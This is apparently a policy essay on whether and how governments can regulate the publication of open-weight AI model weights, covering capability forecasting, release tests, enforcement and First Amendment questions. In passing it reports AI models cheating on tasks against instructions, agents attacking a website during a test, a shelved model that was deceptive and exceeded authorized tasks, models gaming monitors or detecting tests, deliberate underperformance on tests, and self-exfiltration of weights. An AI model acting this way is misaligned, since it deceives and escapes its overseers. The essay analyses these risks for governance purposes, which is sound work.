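Open-weight models also misbehave. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. The tests show that a published model can do this, but not that publishing it made the behavior more likely.

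The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it seems, because we would expect little evidence whether or not the risk was real. OpenAI and Anthropic traced their incidents by searching their own records, but no company holds the records of everyone who runs GLM-5.3. If a downloaded copy did something similar on a private server, its owner might not notice or might prefer not to report it.

Concordia AI and Z.ai describe several ways publication could add to the risk, though they discuss most of them as accidents. For example, fine-tuning by outsiders can make a model behave unpredictably. If a model has learned to game the systems that monitor it, everything built on that model may inherit the flaw.

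The risk depends on how often models start to act against people's wishes and how much they can do before somebody stops them. Concordia AI and Z.ai are right that there is little evidence on how often this happens. Stopping a model is harder after publication, because nobody can then shut down every saved version, which OpenAI was able to do in July. To survive outside its developer's computers, a model would normally have to smuggle out its own weights, but publication makes that step unnecessary.

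The model would still need computers to run on. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means dozens of expensive chips, which somebody has to pay for and might notice missing. Some research into why models misbehave also requires the weights, so publishing them has a benefit that hosted access can't fully match. AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, uses open-weight models for some of its work. For today's models, this benefit may well outweigh the added danger. It would be much harder to say the same of a model whose developer's tests had already shown that it could copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

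## Whether release criteria can be set before training

A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights has to choose when to judge the model. Before training, the developer can say how much computation and what data it plans to use, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. After training, testers can find out, but by then the developer has spent the money and the weights exist. After publication, outsiders may find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to tools, so even an accurate test result can go out of date.

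A developer has more reason to dispute a failed release test once it has paid for training. Suppose training costs $100 million and the developer expects to gain $150 million from publishing. Before training, a 40 percent chance of refusal is enough to stop the project, because 60 percent of $150 million is only $90 million. After training, the $100 million is already spent, and the developer gains the $150 million only if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer will be tempted to argue that the pass mark is too strict or the test irrelevant. Those arguments are harder to make if it accepted the test and the pass mark before training, when it could also have designed the model to meet them. A developer loses less from a failed test if it can still sell hosted access to the model.

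### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Developers make forecasts with scaling laws. They train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with the amount of computation, and extend the curve to the large model they plan to build. This works well for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A common form of the law is:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

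*C* is the training computation, and *E* is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *b* from the small models. But a regulator needs to know whether the model can do particular things, such as write a working cyberattack, and loss predicts that only roughly.

Some forecasts of test scores are quite good. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a law fitted to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. It predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the researchers fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points better than random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. If only large models have a dangerous ability, small ones will score no better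 than guessing, and this method will have no usable scores to extrapolate from.

Performance on many tasks doesn't change smoothly as models get larger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 28 of them did not scale predictably. Larger models did worse on some of these tasks, while on others scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, or showed no trend. Changes in the training data can also make a forecast unreliable. According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to ability across model designs as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that removes dangerous material from its data may therefore have to redo its forecasts.

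In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), Stanford researchers forecast a large model's test scores using small models that would normally score near zero. They give the small models hints of varying strength, which turns one hard test into a range of easier ones. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

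That is impressive for a thousandfold increase in computation, but 10²³ FLOP is only a hundredth of the EU's threshold. An error of 4.3 points also matters near a legal limit. If the limit is 50 percent and the forecast is 47, the regulator doesn't know whether the model will pass. The standard law's error is more worrying because it made the model look weaker than it was.

#### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

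Even a perfect forecast of the base model would leave out much of what happens in post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities and produced large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation.

Last June, for example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time. Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

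Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), yet the company wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". If a developer can underestimate an ability it is working to improve, a regulator relying on a plan filed months earlier will probably do worse. The scores are Z.ai's own, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

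### Computation, tested ability and distance from the frontier

A release rule could use three kinds of criterion, which become available at different times.

| Criterion | When the developer knows the result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Before training, from the plan | Better methods, and much of the effect of post-training |
| Ability after worst-case fine-tuning | After training | Dangers nobody tested for, and later improvements by outsiders |
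| Distance behind the best available models | Shortly before release | How dangerous the model is in absolute terms |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show the weakness of using computation to measure danger. A rule that counted only pretraining would treat them as equally dangerous. Counting post-training as well would show that Z.ai had used more computation, but not that the extra computation went to training in hacking.

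Computation is arguably still the safer measure. The amount used in pretraining won't change, but as MIRI warned in 2024, new techniques can bring out abilities that a developer's tests missed.

The GLM models give the argument some support. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have found much weaker hacking ability than Z.ai got from the same base two months later, and anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could in principle have done the same work. But a compute limit low enough to block every model with such potential would also block many that would never become dangerous, and developers would keep learning to do more with less computation. Computation seems much more useful for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which ones developers may publish.

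#### How hard the testers try

Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, addresses the danger more directly, but the result depends on the testers' skill, time and money. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that, to make GLM-5.3, Z.ai used AI agents to build practice environments modeled on real software projects, and that some exercises took days. A small team of testers with a few weeks probably couldn't have produced a similar improvement.

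A model can do more when given more time, even without further training. Z.ai ran several models on 869 tasks from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. If a regulator allowed the release only of models that solved fewer than 50 tasks, but didn't specify a time limit, K3's developer could meet the requirement by choosing two hours.

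*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes specifying the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register how they will analyze a trial before they see the data. The specification would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. A developer could then not dismiss a bad result by deciding that the simulated attacker was unrealistically capable.

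Careful tests may give no clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon become impossible with current methods. A release rule therefore has to state what happens when the result is uncertain.

#### How far behind is far enough

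A rule could instead let a developer publish any model that is, for example, at least six months behind the best closed ones. Developers can't know before training whether their model will qualify, because their competitors will release new models in the meantime. Whether a model qualifies also depends on how the lag is measured. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. GLM-5.3 would pass a six-month rule on the combined hacking index that Barry used, but on Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models lag by only four months on average, which is too little to pass.

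The gap can disappear on individual tests. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed both by more than 20 points. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the model was behind.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Concordia AI and Z.ai try to bring several kinds of evidence together in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. They ask developers to consider four things:

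1. **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and what oversight there will be. For open weights, this could be anywhere from a hospital to a private server with no oversight.
2. **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Possible attackers range from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with as much money, data and computing as a developer.
3. **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model through fine-tuning.
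4. **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly.

The first three factors determine how much danger the release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more danger than society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year if hospitals and software companies improve their defenses.

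Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude from this that open-weight models need a lower capability threshold than hosted ones, because providers of hosted models keep controls that can make a more capable model safe to offer. The open-weight threshold might rise later if people who study the open model help improve defenses.

The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each of the four dimensions, and it gives no numbers, including for how much lower the threshold for open models should be. This flexibility makes sense because the dangers differ so much, but a developer can't use the framework to work out before training whether its model will qualify for release. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that people will reach different conclusions about the same model.

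#### Three zones

The judgment puts each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer must restrict access or release the model in stages, perhaps by giving it only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

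The yellow zone is the difficult one because its restrictions work only while the developer keeps the weights private. The developer should therefore not publish the weights of a model that still needs those restrictions. If staged access doesn't reduce the risk, the developer should keep restricting access. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining options are measures such as removing it from hosting sites and strengthening defenses.

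#### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Concordia AI and Z.ai offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. In their account, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access, and Z.ai released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai helped write the framework after releasing the model, so it was in effect assessing its own decision.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The weights went online on August 28. SiliconANGLE reported on the day of the announcement that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. Partners may have tested it earlier or with fewer restrictions, but the public two-week delay applied only to the weights.

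That still made sense, because Z.ai could have withdrawn hosted access if something had gone wrong. But it had already said it planned to publish the weights within two weeks, as Moonshot had promised before publishing Kimi K3. The framework doesn't specify a test result that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights. Some of the most useful outside evidence also came too late. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, and Fasano and colleagues showed at the end of that month how easily people could get past the safeguards. Japan's institute followed on October 30.

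The license provides very little protection after publication. It requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took a more lasting approach with the models they consider best at exploiting security flaws. Organizations have to register to use them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two-week delay was better than none, but it looks more like a head start for Z.ai's partners than a test the model could fail.

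### Decisions that can't wait until after training

Some of the most durable protections are only available before pretraining. At that stage, a developer can filter material about biological weapons out of the training data, using less than 1 percent as much computation as training in some cases. If the developer discovers the problem in the finished model, it would have to pretrain a new one to get equivalent protection, which could take more than a hundred times as much computation as filtering.

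The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. Then they tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance that existing safeguards added after training could provide. The filtering did not noticeably weaken the models in other areas.

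Still, training on 300 million tokens takes little computation. At the usual six operations per token for each weight, fine-tuning a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs roughly $15 to $70 on Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips. For a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time, as Kimi K2 does, it would cost $70 to $320. Finding the text is harder, since 300 million tokens would fill about 3,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A lone attacker probably would not manage it, though a government program might. The experiment also doesn't show how much more training would have restored the knowledge.

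Filtering can also have a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge where random guessing would score 25 percent, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Results from these fairly weak models may not carry over to a frontier model that can work out missing steps or look them up.

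More recently, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pretraining. A developer could then withhold the dangerous module and publish the rest, but according to Concordia AI and Z.ai, researchers have shown this only at small scale. The planned size of the model also affects how much an attacker gains by removing its safeguards. These are good reasons to require a safety plan before training, even if the regulator decides on publication later.

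### A finished model held back

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a model after paying to build it. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

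OpenAI probably could not have learned this from a training plan. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will perform a task, but not whether it will mislead the person who assigned it. The case therefore supports making the final release decision after training.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case gives only limited reassurance about open weights. OpenAI set the standards and judged the results itself, and it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready to release in November. A developer with no other model to sell might find it much harder to stop. GPT-6.1 Astra was also going to be a hosted product, so OpenAI could have withdrawn it if the tests had missed the problem.

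### Setting the tests first and deciding afterward

A release rule could combine early commitments with a late decision. For an open-weight model expected to be good at hacking, it might work like this:

1. **Before training**, the developer submits its planned computation, its data filters and its intended form of release. It agrees with the regulator on the tests, the simulated attacker's resources, the time limits and the pass marks.
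2. **After training**, an independent team fine-tunes the model for misuse within the agreed budget and runs the tests.
3. **Before a fixed deadline**, the regulator allows publication, limits the model to hosted access, or orders a delay to answer a specific question. An unclear result means hosted access only.
4. **After any substantial further training**, the developer has the new version tested before publishing it, even if the base model is unchanged.

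The pass mark should be lower than the score considered dangerous, because a published model can be improved later. Suppose the regulator considers a score of 60 on ExploitBench too dangerous for open weights. Post-training multiplied the GLM model's score by about 2.2 in two months. The regulator would divide 60 by 2.2 and set the pass mark at about 27, so that a similar increase wouldn't take a published model past 60. GLM-5.2 would pass with 24.4, but GLM-5.3 would fail with 54.4, even though its score is still below 60. Z.ai could keep selling hosted access to GLM-5.3 while defenders prepared, then ask for another decision.

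This margin comes from a single case, which is weak evidence. If outsiders tripled the score of a model that had passed with 26, it would reach 78, the same as Fable 5. A larger margin would be safer but would block more harmless models. Part of the 2.2-fold increase came from a developer with far more resources than most attackers, so the right margin could be smaller for a model that only small groups are likely to modify.

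Fixing tests in advance creates other problems. Developers may train their models to do badly on those tests while leaving the underlying ability intact. The regulator can reduce this risk by announcing the kind of test and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behavior harder to interpret. A list written before training may also leave out the danger that matters most. If the rule had covered only hacking and biological weapons, GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed despite its deceptiveness.

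The regulator therefore needs some power to change the tests. But if it can change them at any time, the developer loses the certainty that early agreement was meant to provide. One compromise is to let the regulator change the tests until someone has seen the model's results. After that, it could add a test only if training or testing had revealed a specific new danger, and it would have to publish its reasons.

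Training that others do on published weights is the hardest part to cover. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from its own base model, so the fourth step would have required a new test. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company could have done similar post-training without telling Z.ai or any regulator. That company would have had no pretraining run to register, and the last check on its model would have been the one GLM-5.2 passed in June.

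## Whether either kind of rule can be enforced

Retraining a published model is only one way to escape the regulator's attention. Enforcing any rule requires someone to notice violations, preferably in time to stop them, and a penalty that deters most people from breaking it. Large training runs are much easier to notice than uploads, but a release rule requires fewer decisions from regulators and lets them test the finished model before it is published.

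| | Rule on large training runs | Rule on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to watch | Companies that own or rent large clusters | Developers that plan to publish, and anyone else with a copy |
| Signs in advance | Chip purchases, construction, power use | Usually only the developer's own announcement |
| Time a breach takes | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours |
| Remedies afterward | Stop the run, delete the weights, punish the company | Punish the publisher, make the model harder to use |

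### What a regulator can see

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would need roughly 33,000 to 77,000 chips for 100 days, on Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site needs 50 to 115 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 to 100,000 American homes. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center, because satellite images and power-grid monitoring would reveal it. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as much power and is easier to miss.

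A satellite image of a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software meant to recognize training from readings the chips already produce. A cloud company could collect those readings from the machines its customers use. A company that owns its data center could tamper with the readings, so a regulator would need chips with built-in protection against tampering.

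Regulators would get almost no warning of an upload. Over a 10-gigabit connection, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 21 minutes, and one person in any country can start the transfer. Moonshot and Z.ai announced their plans in advance, but both were trying to attract users. Someone who expected to be refused permission would have no reason to announce an upload.

A release rule still requires regulators to make far fewer judgments than a training rule, because they can ignore trial runs and abandoned models. This advantage shrinks if the rule also covers the hundreds of thousands of modified versions that developers have shared. No agency could test them all, so regulators would have to rely on the people who made the most capable ones to come forward.

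The remedies differ even more. A regulator who discovers a forbidden training run in its second month can stop it and order the company to delete the weights. After a forbidden release, punishment comes too late to contain the model, so the threat of it has to work beforehand. If publishing is worth *G* to someone who has a chance *p* of getting caught, a fine deters only if it is larger than:

*G*/*p*

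A company that publishes under its own name is certain to get caught, so if it expects to gain $150 million, any fine above that amount should deter it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose other duties, set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, far too little to deter such a company. For an anonymous uploader with a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be 20 times the gain, and some leakers aren't motivated by money.

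### Training that stays out of sight

Developers can also spread a training run over many smaller sites, which makes it harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already pretrained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. A regulator may have no single place to switch off such a run. According to the paper, if the technique keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training.

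A developer might also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report, much as money launderers split up deposits. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this will be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information with each other.

Rahman estimates that a developer could secretly exceed the EU's threshold with about $31 million of hardware, and California's, which is ten times higher, with about $3.8 billion. Spreading out the work wastes much of the computation, so the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures come from a simulation that extends published results to larger scales, so the true costs could be quite different.

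A company would struggle to spend billions of dollars on chips without leaving purchase records or employing people who might talk. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, encouraging whistleblowers and making owners register smaller clusters. Hiding the largest training runs looks impractical for now, but a well-funded company willing to break the law could hide a run near the EU's threshold.

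#### Smaller capable models

Such a run will also produce a more capable model each year. Rahman's $31 million run is worth about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training. If MIRI is right that the computation needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, a run of that size would match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 months, and distillation could shorten that time.

Lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds to keep up, but regulators would then have to watch many ordinary clusters. A release rule based on tested ability avoids this problem because it applies however little computation the developer used. But it depends on developers knowing that their model is dangerous and submitting it for testing. If a few dozen chips were ever enough to train a dangerous model, thousands of groups could publish one, and neither kind of rule would work well.

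#### Anonymous leaks

A leak gets around a release rule more completely than a hidden training run gets around a training rule. Under a law against unlicensed publication, the person who posted Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 could have been punished if identified, but Meta could not, because it hadn't published them. A developer that was refused permission to publish could even arrange a leak and deny it.

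Lawmakers could address leaks by making developers responsible for the security of their weights, whoever uploads them. A developer could log every access and give each recipient a slightly different copy, which might help investigators trace a leak. But this duty has to begin as soon as the weights exist, before anyone applies to publish them, so a release rule needs the support of at least one rule that applies earlier.

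### What a government can do after publication

Governments can still make a model harder to use after it is published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after a developer has lost control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, one possible chokepoint is the companies that rent out chips, since few people own enough chips to run it.

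Stout wants governments to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, but agrees that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. These companies can do this only for their own customers. For copies that people run elsewhere, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the oversight of models in use, relies instead on controlling the chips. That is a big undertaking for a data center and hardly conceivable for home computers, so these remedies will become weaker as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

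### One country's rule

A country can enforce a release rule only against developers its courts have power over. The United States could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, and it could threaten a foreign company's American business. But if Moonshot uploads a model from China anyway, Americans can download it minutes later. National training rules have the same limit. However, export controls can slow training abroad because large runs need advanced chips from a few suppliers, whereas uploading a model doesn't require those chips.

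A government could instead forbid its own businesses to use foreign open-weight models, as some American officials reportedly considered in July. Dario Amodei argues in his statement for Anthropic that this would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang, for example, would ignore the ban. It might find it slightly harder to rent a ready-made copy of a banned model from an American host, but it could use a foreign host.

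Amodei's argument is about bans on use. It doesn't count against a rule on publishing, which can keep an American model's weights from criminals everywhere, at least until developers elsewhere catch up.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most developers near the frontier. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Each government could check fairly easily whether the other's companies were publishing model weights, because a public release is visible to everyone. Secret training would be harder to detect.

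### Whether weights are speech

An American release rule must also comply with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court has decided whether model weights are speech. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software, or the text that language models produce, is speech.

The First Amendment is rarely an obstacle unless weights count as speech. If they do, the outcome depends on how closely judges examine the law. Strict scrutiny usually applies to laws that target what speech expresses. The government must then show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally. It requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a burden no greater than necessary to serve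 that interest.

#### The encryption cases

Both sides of the debate rely on a 1990s dispute. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him share it or a paper about it. He sued and won.

On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, can be speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely. The judges expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding. Two other appeals courts have since treated source code as protected, though one still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

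Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't help open-weight developers because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are billions of numbers that mainly control what a machine does, and even an expert can't read them. He also rejects the claim that anything people can learn from must be speech. He cites law professor Orin Kerr's point that taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, yet nobody thinks a padlock is speech.

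Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest against AI regulation, and the government would then have to meet a test much like intermediate scrutiny. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. But he notes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. A release rule is therefore easier to defend when the developer can still sell access than when publication is the only way to get the model.

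In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) examine California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to rule out certain extreme dangers or take precautions that are probably impossible once weights are published. They conclude that the bill regulated weights for what they do, not what they express. They compare it to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. But they think a court should strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticize the government, or safety standards that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet.

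#### The argument for strict scrutiny

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, points out that a language model's training data is almost all speech, and that developers decide which texts to include and how much weight to give them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects editorial judgment even when a company compiles other people's speech with algorithms. Paradis sees a language model as another such compilation. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the developer's choices convey a point of view.

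Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights, because they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the music on it is still protected. The comparison helps only up to a point, since a disc plays back a recording that somebody made, while a model produces answers that its developer never saw and might reject. Paradis acknowledges that models generally don't convey particular ideas the way a sentence does, but he sees nothing in existing law that makes this decisive.

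Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. On the other side, Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026) reports law professor Alexander Tsesis's argument that machine-generated text lacks the consciousness of a human speaker, which bears on whether the First Amendment covers it.

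Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about a rule that blocks a model because it can break into computer networks, because such a rule applies equally to a model trained on Fox News and one trained on MSNBC. Paradis would have the better argument if a government refused permission because it disliked a model's politics. He adds that governments have sometimes won national security cases even under strict scrutiny.

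#### Why training looks more like conduct

Training a model means running chips for weeks, and a limit on computation applies regardless of what the training data contains. Mark and Scher write that developing a language model is not "an expressive endeavor", though they think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write for each other to read and discuss. They compare a model to a skyscraper. Architects and builders use its plans to communicate ideas, but the government can still regulate its elevator shafts and fire exits.

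Paradis disagrees about training too, and thinks strict scrutiny should apply to laws that target a language model's size or development, which could include compute thresholds. Barthold considers the choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails to be protected editorial control. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment is also an obstacle to regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values. No court has settled these questions for AI training.

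Some training rules look much safer from a free-speech challenge than others. A duty to guard the weights against theft has almost nothing to do with expression, and a limit on computation has little. A rule specifying which texts developers must leave out of the training data would be much easier to challenge. Yet removing texts about biological weapons before pretraining is one of the few protections that can last after the weights are published. The government might do better to test how easily someone can teach the finished model about such weapons, and let the developer decide how to pass the test.

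### Whether a license to publish is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids expression before it happens. Courts presume that an outright ban of this kind is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

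The government did better in 1979, when a federal district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar details, which shows how quickly an order against one publisher can become pointless. The Supreme Court never reviewed the order, so the case is weak evidence of what today's justices would accept.

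Mark and Scher would treat a license to publish weights as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts accept more readily than a ban. If weights turn out to be speech, the licensing system would need four safeguards:

1. Clear standards for granting or refusing a license.
2. Prompt decisions.
3. Review by a court.
4. A burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Courts don't require these safeguards for rules that regulate only when, where or how people speak, regardless of content. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to include both rules of this kind and rules based on content. Testing whether a model tries to escape its sandbox concerns its behavior, but testing whether it explains how to make a pathogen concerns the content of its answers and might face strict scrutiny.

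Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They infer that a risk can justify a restriction before the harm is imminent. They expect this argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

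The same analysis would apply to hosted access, which Mark and Scher treat alongside open release. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because agencies can't claim such broad power under existing laws. They add that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) likewise finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher favor strict controls on dangerous AI. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents their analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the team's usual expertise.

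#### Licensing with speech protections

Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway, so that regulation can proceed without waiting for the courts. Mark and Scher give similar advice, because a court could strike down the whole system if lawmakers assume that weights are unprotected.

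The federal framework of August 2026 would be a poor model for such a license because it is unpublished. Developers can't tell whether the standards are clear, or whether officials are following them, without being able to read them.

The release procedure sketched earlier does better on clear standards and prompt decisions, and Congress could easily add a right of appeal. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because the procedure doesn't allow publication when test results are unclear. If courts decide that weights are speech and that a license to publish them is a prior restraint, the government would have to justify each refusal, and some models with unclear results would be published. If courts decide that weights are not speech, Congress could require developers to prove that a model is safe enough to publish.
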